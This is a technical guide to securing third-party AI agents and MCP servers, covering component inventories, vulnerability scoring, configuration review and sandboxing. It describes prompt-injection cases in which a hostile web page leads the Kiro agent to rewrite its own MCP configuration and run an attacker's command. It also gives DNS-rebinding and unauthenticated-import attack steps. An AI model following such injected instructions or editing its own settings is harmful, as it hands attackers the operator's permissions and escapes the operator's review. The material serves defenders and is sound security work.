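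An auditor can test whether the entries describe the right files by computing the hashes of some installed components and comparing them with those in the list. A mismatch may mean an unrecorded update, tampering, or a list made from a different build. Both hashes must be of the same files, because a hash copied from a lock file often belongs to the downloaded archive and won't match the unpacked files. The list may also lack hashes. In tests by Prado and colleagues, cdxgen recorded hashes for about 98% of packages, while Syft and Trivy recorded none.

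The auditor can also choose running agents and servers at random, on different machines and at different times of day, and look for each one on the list. If the auditor samples 59 components this way and finds all of them on the list, they can be about 95% confident that it omits fewer than 5% of the components the sample could have included. Checking the list against the machines finds entries for software that is no longer installed.

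Radanliev and colleagues call for human review when more than 2% of the expected components are missing or have the wrong hash. They offer no evidence for that limit, and a percentage treats all components alike, even though one missing server that holds an email password matters more than twenty missing text libraries.

### When to make a new list

CISA's rule that each release needs a new SBOM is a minimum, because agents and their tools also change between releases. *Same Name, Different Server* found that half of the MCP servers with more than one version had changed what they advertise, two in five silently. It also found that 370 had moved to a different host under the same name.

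| When | What to renew |
|---|---|
| Every build or release | SBOM and graph of agents |
| Every start of a server with no fixed version | Version, hash and dependencies |
| Every day | Configuration files; addresses and advertised tools of remote servers |
| Every hour, or continuously | Running processes |
| Any new agent, tool, model, prompt, credential or permission | The entries for the agents affected |
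| A security incident or a failed completeness test | Everything |

These intervals are a judgement, as none of the studies compared different intervals. Scan time is seldom a reason to wait longer, since the Windows detector takes about 0.15 seconds per scan and AgentFlow takes 14 seconds for a typical project. Reviewing the changes takes more time, so the operator should have a program compare each new list with the last and show a person only the differences.

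Dated copies of old lists are worth keeping. When a flaw becomes public, the purchasing department will want to know whether the vulnerable version was running last month as well as today.

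## Scanning for known vulnerabilities and deciding which to fix first

Once the purchasing department has a list of its components, a scanner can compare it with public records of known flaws. This is quick and often produces more findings than anyone can fix in a week. Most of the effort goes into deciding which findings matter and working out what the scanner could not have found.

### How a scanner matches a component to a flaw

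A scanner needs a name that identifies the same component in the SBOM and in the vulnerability database. Many SBOMs use package URLs, such as `pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git@2025.9.25`, which give the registry, package and version. The Open Source Vulnerabilities database (OSV) also organizes its records by registry and package name. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) uses Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) identifiers, which give the vendor, product and version.

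The scanner looks up the records for each component by name and compares the installed version with the affected range. If the version is in that range, the scanner reports the flaw, usually with the first fixed version. It relies on the machine-readable data, so it would flag version 2025.12.17 of Anthropic's Git server for the missing path check, even though that version is fixed according to OSV's written description.

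New records appear for old software all the time, so the department should rerun the comparison every day, even if nothing on its machines has changed.

A match can fail because a flaw has no record, as with the four that Glow Labs found in archived MCP servers. Searching both databases helps because OSV holds some advisories without CVE numbers, but neither contains unpublished flaws. A match can also fail because the list has the wrong name for a package, such as `react-dom` for `@hot-loader/react-dom`, so the scanner searches the wrong records.

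Copied code is harder to find. If the vendor pasted a web-page parser into the research agent's own source files, an SBOM generator that reads lock files would not list the parser, so the scanner would not check it. The scanner would also miss any other component that isn't on the list, such as a server that a package runner downloaded after the inventory was made.

Matching also produces false alarms. Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an old version of a package without moving to the new release. A scanner that relies only on the original project's version numbers will keep reporting the flaw.

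### The databases in late 2026

On 15 April 2026, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, stopped trying to analyse every CVE (NIST, 2026). It had aimed to "enrich" each record by adding a severity score and a list of affected products. It enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020.

Every CVE still enters NIST's database. According to ITPro, NIST now enriches records of flaws in three groups: those in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, those in software the federal government uses, and those in software a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, but users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record.

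A little-known MCP server will seldom belong to any of the three groups. Its record may have no CPE identifier, in which case a scanner that matches only on CPE will report nothing. Tenable sells a scanner, so it has a commercial interest in warning about this dependence on the NVD, but its reasoning is sound. Searching OSV by package name avoids the problem for most open-source packages.

The number of records has since grown much faster. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives two counts for the year to mid-November: 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU, which counted 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. The total has also risen because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock. Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 records in the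 first eight months, so about 40,000 more appeared in the next two and a half months, nearly as many as NIST enriched in all of 2025.

NIST and CISA are both working to improve the vulnerability databases. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports a consultation in August, and *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a September framework for better CVE data. For now, an operator should treat a missing severity score as unknown rather than low.

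### Four questions about each finding

A match shows only that a flawed package is present, so the department still has to find out whether the flaw matters in its own workflow.

| Question | How to answer it | Web-page library in the research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flawed package present? | Match the component list against the databases | Yes, in an affected version |
| Can the agent reach the flawed code? | Trace which functions and tools call it | Yes, through the web reader |
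| Does the agent exercise that code? | Record what runs during real tasks | Yes, on almost every search |
| Does the flaw cause harm here? | Check permissions, credentials and network rules | Yes, an attacker gets the database token and the shared notes |

The number of findings can fall sharply between the first question and the last, as it did in the ARIS test with OSCAR.

The vendor can answer the second question best because it has the research agent's source code. Only the department can answer the fourth, because it chose the token and the folder permissions.

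### VEX statements

A supplier can use VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) to state in machine-readable form whether a known vulnerability affects a particular product, using one of four status values.

| Status | Meaning | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | Attackers can't exploit the flaw in this product | Check the reason and keep the statement |
| Affected | Attackers may be able to exploit it | Follow the supplier's advice, or contain the product |
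| Fixed | This version contains the correction | Confirm that this version is installed |
| Under investigation | The supplier doesn't know yet | Treat the product as affected for now |

A VEX statement that a product is "not affected" should give a reason, such as that the supplier left the vulnerable function out of the build. Scanners can use these statements to hide findings, so a mistaken statement can hide a real flaw. The department should keep the hidden findings and review them when the product changes. VEX can't cover a flaw that has no identifier.

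### Do static lists overstate the risk?

In *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues argue that matching a static list of components against CVE records overstates the risk in AI systems. Agents often include packages for optional tools that never run, and network rules may block an attack on the tools that do. They present a system that generates VEX statements from three checks: whether the component is present, whether it became active during a run, and whether the operator's rules leave an attack possible. If any answer is no, the system marks the product "not affected".

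The researchers tested the system on about 10,000 component entries, some from public container images and some synthetic. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.71 with static matching to 0.96. Recall, the share of real problems found, rose from 0.88 to 0.92. In 9% of the workloads, the flaw was in a web-request library that only an optional tool used. The system marked these workloads "not affected" where network rules blocked outgoing connections, and "affected" where the tool was making outside calls.

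Static lists very probably overstate the risk, but these figures are poor evidence of how much. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent record of which flaws attackers could exploit. The figures also look inconsistent. If the precision and recall came from one set of flaws, false alarms should have fallen by almost 90%, but the reported fall is 37–42%.

The activity check is the weakest for agents. A tool that stayed idle during the test may run later because a hostile web page causes the model to call it. Radanliev and colleagues concede that their method can miss attack paths that no test run triggered. A network rule that the department has tested is a good reason to mark a flaw "not affected". If the only evidence is that the code hasn't run yet, the department can reasonably postpone the fix but shouldn't close the finding.

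### Severity, probability and known attacks

CVSS rates how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could exploit it, but not whether anyone will. Its scores are also becoming harder to compare, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the CVE's submitter, which may be the vendor of the faulty product, has supplied one.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will try to exploit a given flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes new estimates daily. They come from a statistical model trained on recorded attacks, so they are probably less informative about an MCP server with a few hundred users than about a popular firewall. The estimates can also go out of date quickly. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers are getting better at using AI to turn published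 patches into working attacks.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions in 2026 up to 27 November, against 224 in 2025. The number of CVE records has grown much faster, and KIberblick reports VulnCheck's estimate that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited one of the 1,415 vulnerabilities listed in Microsoft's October 2026 release.

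Organisations should therefore fix flaws in the catalogue before almost all others, whatever their CVSS scores. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, describes a flaw in SAP's portal software that CISA added on 20 November. It scored only 6.5, but federal agencies had three days to deal with it. An organisation that fixed only flaws scoring 7 or more would not have fixed this one.

A weekly scan is too slow for flaws with three-day deadlines. Seven of the twelve exploited flaws that CISA added to its catalogue between 26 October and 4 November had such deadlines (Maldonado, 2026, *CISA añade doce fallos explotados en diez días y siete urgentes*). Three of the twelve had no patch, so operators could only contain the affected component or switch it off.

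Attackers may be exploiting a flaw that isn't in CISA's catalogue. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, counted 674 listings in the first eight months of 2026, more than twice CISA's total for almost eleven months.

### AIVSS, a score for agents

None of these measures accounts for what an agent can do. OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to address this. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, and the security vendor Spektion still described that version as current in mid-2026.

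The assessor gives an agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors: autonomy, tools, natural-language control, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and ability to modify itself. The sum of these scores, F, goes into two formulas:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × M

T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if neither is known. M is 1 for weak or no protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. CVSS must be a version 4 score.

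In OWASP's supply-chain example, an agent loads a sabotaged library that takes over the agent's machine. The CVSS score is 9.3, F is 6.5, T is 0.97 and M is 1. The uplift is 0.7 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 0.44, and adding it to the CVSS score gives an AIVSS score of 9.7 after rounding.

With the same F, T and M, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0 would get 6.3, so the formula squeezes the entire CVSS range into scores between 6.3 and 10. All ten of OWASP's examples are rated High or Critical, including one with a CVSS score of 2.1. Strong protections lower even a CVSS score of 10 to 6.7, which is Medium. If the department gave every flaw in the research agent the same F, T and M, AIVSS would rank them in the same order as CVSS.

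OWASP presents no evidence that AIVSS scores predict attacks or losses. It calls the 0.67 "provisional" and plans to adjust it using results from real deployments. It also warns against averaging scores or treating 9.7 as worse than 9.4. For low-severity flaws with a large uplift, it recommends restricting the agent rather than focusing on the patch. That makes sense for a design weakness, such as accepting instructions from anyone, but patching a coding mistake removes the flaw regardless of the agent's permissions.

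The ten factors make a useful checklist of what an attacker would gain, but the final number isn't yet a good basis for deciding what to fix first.

### Ranking five findings in the purchasing department

Suppose a scan of the four-component workflow finds five flaws, none of them in CISA's catalogue. All the values here are invented.

| Finding | Component and flaw | CVSS | EPSS | What an attacker could do |
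|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Report writer: image library can run commands | 9.8 | 0.4% | Send email as the department |
| B | Orchestrator: web framework crashes on a malformed request | 8.7 | 2% | Stop the workflow |
| C | Research agent: web-page library can run commands | 8.1 | 20% | Take the database token and change shared notes |
| D | Document reader: PDF library can read other files | 6.5 | 10% | Read contracts and copy them into shared notes |
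| E | Research agent: logging package accepts false entries | 5.3 | 0.5% | Mislead an investigator |

The department would fix them in the order A, B, C, D, E if it used CVSS alone. For a second ranking, it rates the possible harm from 1 to 5 based on the agent's permissions and multiplies that rating by the EPSS probability.

| New rank | Finding | EPSS × harm | Result | Rank by CVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
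| 1 | C | 0.20 × 4 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 2 | D | 0.10 × 5 | 0.50 | 4 |
| 3 | B | 0.02 × 2 | 0.04 | 2 |
| 4 | A | 0.004 × 4 | 0.016 | 1 |
| 5 | E | 0.005 × 1 | 0.005 | 5 |

C comes first because the research agent opens strangers' web pages every day. D has the second-lowest CVSS score, but it can expose contracts, and suppliers send the department PDF files. A can drop to the bottom of the list if the report writer never opens images and the developers confirm that no tool can call the image library.

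The harm ratings are rough judgements, so it is worth testing whether different ones would change the order. C stays ahead of D unless the department lowers C's rating from 4 to 2. If CISA added D to its catalogue, the department should fix D first without recalculating, because the catalogue lists vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited.

### The chance that attackers exploit at least one flaw

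Even if each flaw is unlikely to be exploited, a long list can carry a substantial combined risk. If pᵢ is the probability for flaw i and the flaws are independent, the chance that attackers exploit at least one is:

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The ∏ sign multiplies the terms for all the flaws together. For the five findings, the formula gives 1 − (0.996 × 0.98 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.995), or about 30%. Fixing A and B, the top two by CVSS, lowers this only to 28%, while fixing C and D lowers it to 3%. A hundred flaws at 1% each would give 63%.

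EPSS covers attacks anywhere, so the 30% is the chance that someone exploits at least one of these flaws within 30 days. The chance of a break-in at the department is probably much lower, but EPSS can't estimate it.

The formula's assumption that the flaws are exploited independently is also doubtful. One attacker may add several flaws to the same automated toolkit, and two agents may share the same vulnerable library. When flaws tend to be exploited together, the chance of at least one attack is lower than the formula gives, but the chance of several at once is higher. But an attacker who already has one way in may not bother with the others, which raises the chance of at least one attack. However the five flaws are related, the true chance of at least one attack lies between 20%, the largest single probability, and 33%, the sum of all five.

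### Scanners for MCP servers and skills

A package scanner doesn't examine the text that a server or skill gives to the model, or look for new mistakes in the server's own code. Specialised scanners cover some of this. Kumar and colleagues describe Cisco's MCP scanner, which detects malicious tools with three methods: Cisco's inspection service, pattern-matching rules in a format that malware researchers use, and a language model used as a judge.

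Pattern rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but an attacker can evade them by rewording an instruction. A language model handles new wording better, although its results can vary and the text it checks may contain instructions meant to influence it. Checking instructions is most important for skills, which may consist almost entirely of instructions and include few packages to match against known vulnerabilities.

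An operator can look for ordinary coding mistakes with code-analysis tools such as CodeQL or fuzzers such as ToFu. Unlike package matching, these tools can find flaws that have no CVE number.

No independent test seems to have measured both the misses and the false alarms of these scanners on servers with known flaws. The study by Ananto and colleagues partly measures the misses. Of the servers where ToFu found confirmed bugs, the code review by Claude Sonnet 5 missed 40%, and Cisco's scanner must have missed at least 61%. But Cisco's scanner looks mainly for malicious tools, and these bugs were accidental. The comparison also favours ToFu, because it counts only servers where ToFu found bugs and the researchers built ToFu themselves.

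The evidence on false alarms also comes from the tools' own developers. About one in four of AgentFlow's reports is a false alarm, which is manageable for one project but creates a lot of wasted work across hundreds.

An operator can test a scanner before relying on it. The department could scan an old version of Anthropic's Git server that lacks the path check, then the corrected version. A package scanner should report the CVE only for the old one. If a code scanner gives the same warning for both, the warning is about something other than that flaw. Some MCP scanners start a server to read its tool descriptions, so the department should run the test on a machine that holds no real credentials.

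## Checking the configuration before an agent is admitted

A scan might find no known flaws in the purchasing department's research agent even though anyone in the company can open its control page. The department should therefore check the agent's settings before it joins the workflow, using a test machine with no real credentials and installing the agent as it will be in practice. The check should test whether the settings work as well as read them, because a program may not enforce its own settings, as happened with the path restriction in Anthropic's Git server.

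The review below starts with who can reach the agent, then covers what the agent can do and who can change it.

### Who can connect, and through which interface

The reviewer first lists the people and programs that need to connect to the research agent. The orchestrator has to send it requests, and one administrator has to use the control page. If any other person or program can connect, the reviewer should find out why.

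The next check is which network address the agent listens on. A program that listens on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, accepts connections only from the same machine. A program that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all of the machine's network interfaces, so anyone on the company network may be able to connect.

The reviewer should list the open ports on the server itself and then try each one from another machine. An outside test alone can miss a port that the agent has left open behind a firewall. An agent in a container often has to listen on 0.0.0.0, and its exposure then depends on the address at which the host machine publishes the port.

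### DNS rebinding

Even a server that listens only on loopback can receive requests from a hostile website, because the user's browser runs on the same machine. Browsers normally limit this with the same-origin policy, which lets a site's scripts read responses only from that site. The browser identifies a site by its protocol, name and port. DNS rebinding bypasses the policy by changing which machine the name points to.

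1. The attacker sets up a website on the same port number that the local server uses, and a developer opens it.
2. The browser looks up the site's name in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses, and loads a page with a script from the attacker's machine.
3. The attacker makes the same name lead to 127.0.0.1.
4. The script sends another request to that name. The request now goes to the server on the developer's own machine, and the browser lets the script read the answer because the name and port have not changed.

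The request still contains the attacker's site name in its Host header, so a local server can stop the attack by rejecting names it doesn't recognise. Requiring a password or token also works, because the script doesn't have one.

Older versions of the MCP TypeScript development kit didn't block rebinding attacks by default. According to Docker's *CVE-2025-66414*, the attack worked on servers that used HTTP, ran on the local machine and required no authentication. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) adds that the attack didn't affect servers using stdio, which exchange messages directly with the agent's application and open no network port. The Python kit had the same insecure default, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025).

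The problem has reappeared in other agent software. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows set-up in which an attacker could use rebinding to plant lasting instructions in a local model. Paperclip, an open-source program for running teams of agents, treated every loopback request as the administrator's when it ran in local mode. Layani's *Breaking the Paperclip* (2026) describes how a web page could use this to add an agent and run commands on the developer's machine.

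Sources differ on which Paperclip version fixed the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-77087 Detail* (2026) lists versions before 0.3.1 as affected, while Layani's summary gives 2026.416.0 as the fixed version for all his findings. A reviewer can instead test the installed program by sending it a request with a made-up host name and checking that the program rejects it.

### How the agent authenticates callers

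Versions 2.5.6 to 4.6.33 of PraisonAI, an open-source framework for multi-agent workflows, included a server with authentication turned off in its code (CVE-2026-44338). GCVE's *GHSA-6RMH-7XCM-CPXJ* (2026), a copy of the original advisory, explains that the function meant to check callers approved everyone while the setting was off. The server also listened on all network interfaces. Anyone who could reach it could list the agents and start the workflow.

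The server ignored the text of the caller's message, so an outsider could start the workflow but not give it new instructions. The damage depended on what the operator had built. An outsider could at least run up the operator's bill for model use, and a workflow that sent emails would send them again.

Someone looked for exposed servers very soon after the vulnerability was disclosed, according to *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026), which reports observations from monitoring systems that the security company Sysdig runs at several cloud providers. GitHub published the advisory at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. At 17:40, less than four hours later, a scanner that identified itself as CVE-Detector/1.0 requested the list of agents. However, the NVD had published the CVE record on 8 May, so the scanner's operator may have known about the vulnerability for about 75 hours.

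The scanner never tried to start a workflow. Clark thinks it was marking exposed servers for a later attack, though a researcher counting such servers might have sent the same request. Either way, if an operator had gone live with the default settings and planned to add a password the following week, the scanner would have found the server first.

Version 4.6.34 fixed the original server, but PraisonAI also had a command that generated a server for the user. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-465* (2026) lists versions up to 4.6.39 as still generating one without authentication. Rapid7 lists this second flaw as CVE-2026-47393, fixed in 4.6.40. An operator could have installed the first fix, followed the documented steps and still ended up with a server that had no authentication. Upgrading the package also doesn't rewrite a server file that the command has already generated.

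To test authentication, the reviewer sends every address the agent offers one request with no credentials and another with a wrong password or token. In its sign-in mode, Paperclip passed anonymous requests on and relied on the code for each address to reject them. Layani found several addresses without that check, including one that returned data about agents' work to anyone who knew a run's number.

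Application logs are a poor substitute for this test. Clark notes that a stranger's successful request to an open PraisonAI server looks the same in the logs as a legitimate one.

### Which tools and permissions are on by default

If someone gets in, the agent's tools largely determine what the intruder can do. Clark says PraisonAI workflows commonly include tools that run code, read and write files, or send web requests. Clark and colleagues give the example of LibreChat, a chat application that can use MCP servers. LibreChat had a flaw (CVE-2026-22252) because it was too permissive about which commands it would run.

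The reviewer should list the tools in a fresh installation and switch off any that the job doesn't require. The research agent needs only its web reader, database search and note writer. Telling the model not to use the other tools is weak protection, because a hostile web page may contain instructions that lead it to use them. The reviewer should also try calling a disabled tool directly, because the program may only have hidden it from the model.

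Permissions also depend on the operating-system account that runs the agent. In Paperclip, commands launched by an agent run with the rights of the server's account, which may include access to source code and stored passwords. The research agent should have its own account with access only to the shared notes and its program files. (A sandbox can restrict it further.)

### Where the agent keeps secrets

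Kiro, Amazon's code editor with a built-in AI agent, saved the user's login token in a file that other users of the same computer could read. AWS's *CVE-2026-11931* (2026) attributes this to incorrect default file permissions on macOS and Linux, which version 0.11.133 corrected. Even on a laptop with one user, other programs could read the file. On a shared server, a flaw in one agent could expose another agent's token.

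A secret written into the program itself is harder to deal with. He et al. list a flaw of this kind in Arcade's MCP software (CVE-2025-66454). Tighter file permissions don't help if every copy of the software contains the same secret, because an attacker can read it in their own copy.

The department can check how the research agent handles secrets by giving it a distinctive fake database token, running a few tasks, and searching the program's files, logs, shared notes and outgoing messages for the token. The token should appear only in one protected file and in requests to the test database. The tasks should include a failed database login, since error messages often include details of the failed request.

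### Whether the agent can install or update code

Importing a settings file can amount to installing a program. Paperclip groups agents into "companies", and users can import a ready-made company as a bundle of files. The bundle can specify a command for an agent to run on the server. Creating a company directly required administrator rights, but importing one did not.

By default, anyone who could reach a Paperclip server in sign-in mode could open an account without confirming an email address. They could then request a long-lasting API key and approve the request themselves. With that key, they could import a company containing an agent and a command of their choice. When they started the agent, the server would run the command. This flaw, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.

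Paperclip was designed to run commands. The mistake was to treat an import as only a transfer of data, when it could also determine what the server ran. Layani compares the imported bundle to a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building a container, and advises operators to review and approve agent configuration as they would code. Paperclip version 2026.416.0 requires administrator rights to import a new company.

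He and colleagues include a case in which clicking a specially made link could add an MCP server to the application Dive without proper confirmation from the user (CVE-2026-23523).

The reviewer should try to import a harmless plugin using an ordinary account, record what the agent downloads when it starts, and check whether automatic updates are on.

### Who can change the configuration

An agent that can edit its own settings can change them after a reviewer has checked them. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes how this happened in Kiro. A developer asked Kiro to read a web page that contained hidden instructions. Kiro followed them and added a server with the attacker's start command to its MCP configuration file. It then reloaded the file and ran the command with the developer's permissions.

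The developer had approved only the request to fetch the page. Kiro sometimes showed a warning that the configuration had changed, but it reloaded the file whatever the developer answered. A reviewer testing an approval prompt should therefore answer no and check that the tool does not proceed.

Fishbein reported the flaw in February 2026, and AWS said in April that it had released a fix. Amazon did not issue a CVE number for it, so an ordinary scan would miss it. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026) covers a closely related flaw reported by the security company Cymulate. Like the first flaw, it let outside instructions make Kiro write to files that can trigger commands, and AWS fixed it in version 0.11. The bulletin's example is a task file that runs when the user opens a folder, and the GCVE (2026) copy of the CVE record doesn't mention MCP configuration. Kiro had a similar problem in 2025, when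 Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* showed that injected instructions could add a malicious MCP server. The department should therefore repeat the test with every release.

Protecting the configuration file may not be enough, because an agent may be able to change its settings another way. In Paperclip, agents could update their own configuration through the program's API, and the server later ran a command stored in one of the fields. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026), an attacker with an agent's API key could use this to take control of the server. The reviewer should try to change the settings through the file, through the API, and by asking the agent to do it.

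### Why the deployed configuration differs from the tested one

A vendor can test its agent carefully and still leave customers exposed, because customers run it with different settings. Paperclip's local mode and sign-in mode had different flaws, so testing one would have revealed little about the other. Settings can also come from several places. In PraisonAI's deployment software, the default address was 127.0.0.1, but users who followed the sample file would set it to 0.0.0.0 and leave authentication off. Someone who checked only the default would have concluded that the server was private.

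The operator makes further changes after installation. For example, an engineer may open a port to fix a connection problem and forget to close it. The department should therefore test the installed agent and save a hash of the approved settings, then repeat the tests after any change to the agent, its server or the network.

The vendor and the operator are each responsible for part of the result. A reasonable division is:

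| Setting | Vendor's responsibility | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Network interface | Use loopback by default and in sample files | Choose the address and firewall rules for the real server |
| Authentication | Require it by default and enforce it at every address | Set passwords and tokens, and close open registration |
| Tools | Leave powerful tools off | Enable only what the job requires |
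| Secrets | Restrict access to secret files and keep secrets out of the code | Issue a separate credential with few rights |
| Configuration | Prevent agents from changing their own settings | Decide who may change them, and review each change |

Paperclip's developers corrected the rights required for an import, but they kept open registration because it helps new users join more easily. An operator who doesn't want strangers to open accounts still has to switch off open registration.

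### The case for permissive defaults

Open settings make an agent easy to try, and a login screen seems pointless if the program runs on a laptop and nobody else can reach it. A young open-source project may also lose users if they must first create certificates and accounts. He et al. attribute the access-control flaws in their dataset to this preference for easy set-up.

The argument is reasonable for a program that only its own user can reach. A stdio server comes close to that, but a server on loopback may not, because a malicious website can use DNS rebinding to reach it. People also tend to copy settings chosen for a laptop to a shared server with the rest of the project, especially when the vendor's sample deployment file contains the same settings.

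A server can be easy to set up without being open. A program can create a random password when it first starts and open the control page with the password already filled in. It can also refuse to start if the user asks it to listen on all interfaces without authentication. PraisonAI's newer server command listens on loopback by default and supports an API key, so the project itself found a safer default practical. Permissive defaults therefore save little time compared with the harm they can cause an operator who doesn't notice them.

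### An admission checklist for the research agent

Suppose the department installs the research agent on a test machine with the vendor's default settings. The checklist below gives a test, a pass condition and an invented result for each item.

| Check | Test | Pass condition | First result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers | List all accounts and keys, then try to create a new account | Only the orchestrator and the named administrator have access, and registration is closed | Pass |
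| Network interface | List open ports on the server and try each from another machine | The control page accepts only local connections, and the request port accepts only the orchestrator | Fail: the control page opens from any office computer |
| DNS rebinding | From the server, send the control page a request with a made-up host name and no password | The agent refuses it | Fail: the page opens |
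| Authentication | Call every address with no credentials, then with wrong ones | The agent refuses every call | Fail: the control page asks for no password |
| Tools | List the tools in a fresh installation and call a disabled one directly | Only the web reader, database search and note writer work | Fail: a command shell is also on |
| Permissions | From the agent's account, try to open a contract and send an email | The operating system blocks both | Pass |
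| Secrets | Run tasks with a dummy token and search for copies | The token is in one file that only the agent's account can read, and the agent sends it only to the database | Pass |
| Installing code | Import a harmless plugin from an ordinary account and record downloads at start-up | The import fails, and the agent downloads no code | Pass |
| Configuration | Try to change the settings through the file, the API and a request to the agent | All three attempts fail, and the hash of the settings stays the same | Fail: the agent can edit its settings file |

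The department can correct four of the five failures itself. It restricts the control page to local connections, switches off the command shell, and sets a password, which also stops the rebinding attack. It then repeats the whole checklist, because changing one setting can affect another.

The department corrects the fifth by making the administrator the owner of the settings file and giving the agent read-only access. If the agent still works and passes every test, the department can admit it. An employee other than the one who requested the agent should make that decision, to avoid the kind of self-approval that Paperclip allowed.

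The department should refuse the agent if it won't start without permission to change its settings, because a hostile web page might use that permission to get the agent to switch the command shell back on or remove the password. The department should also refuse the agent if it can't run one of the tests and the vendor can't supply equivalent evidence. The department can tell the vendor which line failed and test a corrected version later, while an employee does the supplier searches by hand.

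## Running third-party agents in a sandbox

The research agent can pass every item on the admission checklist and still contain an undiscovered flaw. A sandbox limits the damage if an attacker finds it first. Without a sandbox, an MCP server on a developer's laptop normally has all of the developer's file permissions. *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access by such servers, points out that running the server as a separate process doesn't change this. Bishop Fox's *Otto-Support* describes a scanner that lists what a server with those permissions can read, including cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys to other machines.

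Many people seem to run agents without a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. He recruited mostly through his own contacts, a start-up community and a university course, so the figure is only a rough guide.

### Five kinds of sandbox

A program must make a system call to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file or a network connection. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host machine's kernel a program can still reach. This matters because an attacker may be able to escape the sandbox through a flaw in a shared kernel.

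The lightest kind of sandbox relies on operating-system permissions. An operator can give the agent its own user account and, on Linux, add Landlock, which limits the files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. The agent still shares the host's kernel and works directly on the host's files where the rules allow it. These permissions suit a component that the operator broadly trusts but that may have a bug or follow a hostile instruction. They would have contained the missing path check in Anthropic's Git server, because the kernel would have blocked access to any repository the operator had not allowed. They offer less protection against an attacker who can run code and knows of a kernel flaw. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox of this kind and excludes kernel flaws from the threats it covers.

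A container gives a program its own view of the machine. Linux namespaces hide other processes, files and network connections, and control groups (cgroups) cap the use of memory and processor time. A container is also a convenient way to keep an agent's installation from altering other software on the machine. But all containers on a machine share its kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a sandbox for agents, notes that a kernel bug therefore affects them all. Containers make sense for a buggy or badly behaved component, but they are a weak choice if an attacker is likely to run their own code.

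Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called Sentry, between the container and the host. Sentry is an ordinary program that handles the container's system calls and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker who tries to exploit a flaw in the Linux kernel will usually reach Sentry instead. The host's kernel still runs Sentry, so the isolation is weaker than that of a full virtual machine, according to *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025). Some programs fail because gVisor doesn't support every system call. gVisor is useful for code that an attacker might take over, especially on machines that can't run virtual machines.

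A micro virtual machine, or microVM, has its own kernel. Amazon Web Services built Firecracker, a microVM system, for its Lambda service. Firecracker uses the processor's virtualisation features to separate the guest kernel from the host, and it leaves out most of the devices that an ordinary virtual machine emulates, such as USB and graphics. The guest still shares the physical hardware, and the host runs the small program that manages the virtual machine. To escape, an attacker has to find a flaw in that program or in the host's virtualisation code. A microVM is worthwhile when attackers may run their own code on a machine that holds valuable data or serves several customers. Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM over their own product for hostile code from several customers.

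WebAssembly isolates a plugin inside a program. A developer compiles the plugin into a portable format, and a program called a runtime executes it. The plugin can use only its own block of memory and the functions the runtime provides, so it can't open a file unless the operator provides a function for that. The plugin still shares the runtime's process and the host's kernel, and a flaw in the runtime could expose both. V8 isolates, which separate pieces of JavaScript within one program, have a similar boundary. WebAssembly suits small plugins from unknown authors, such as a document converter. It is seldom practical for a finished agent, which usually needs a full operating system.

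### Start-up time and speed

Two recent tests measured start-up times. *Nanvix* (2026), which presents a competitor to Firecracker, timed how long a small web program on a server took to start and answer its first request. Wang and Zheng timed a one-line command on a workstation. The figures are medians.

| Test | Type of isolation | Time to start |
|---|---|---|
| *Nanvix* | None | 3 ms |
| *Nanvix* | gVisor | 161 ms |
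| *Nanvix* | Firecracker, fresh start | 1,055 ms |
| *Nanvix* | Firecracker, from a snapshot | 69 ms |
| Wang and Zheng | Sandlock (operating-system permissions) | 6 ms |
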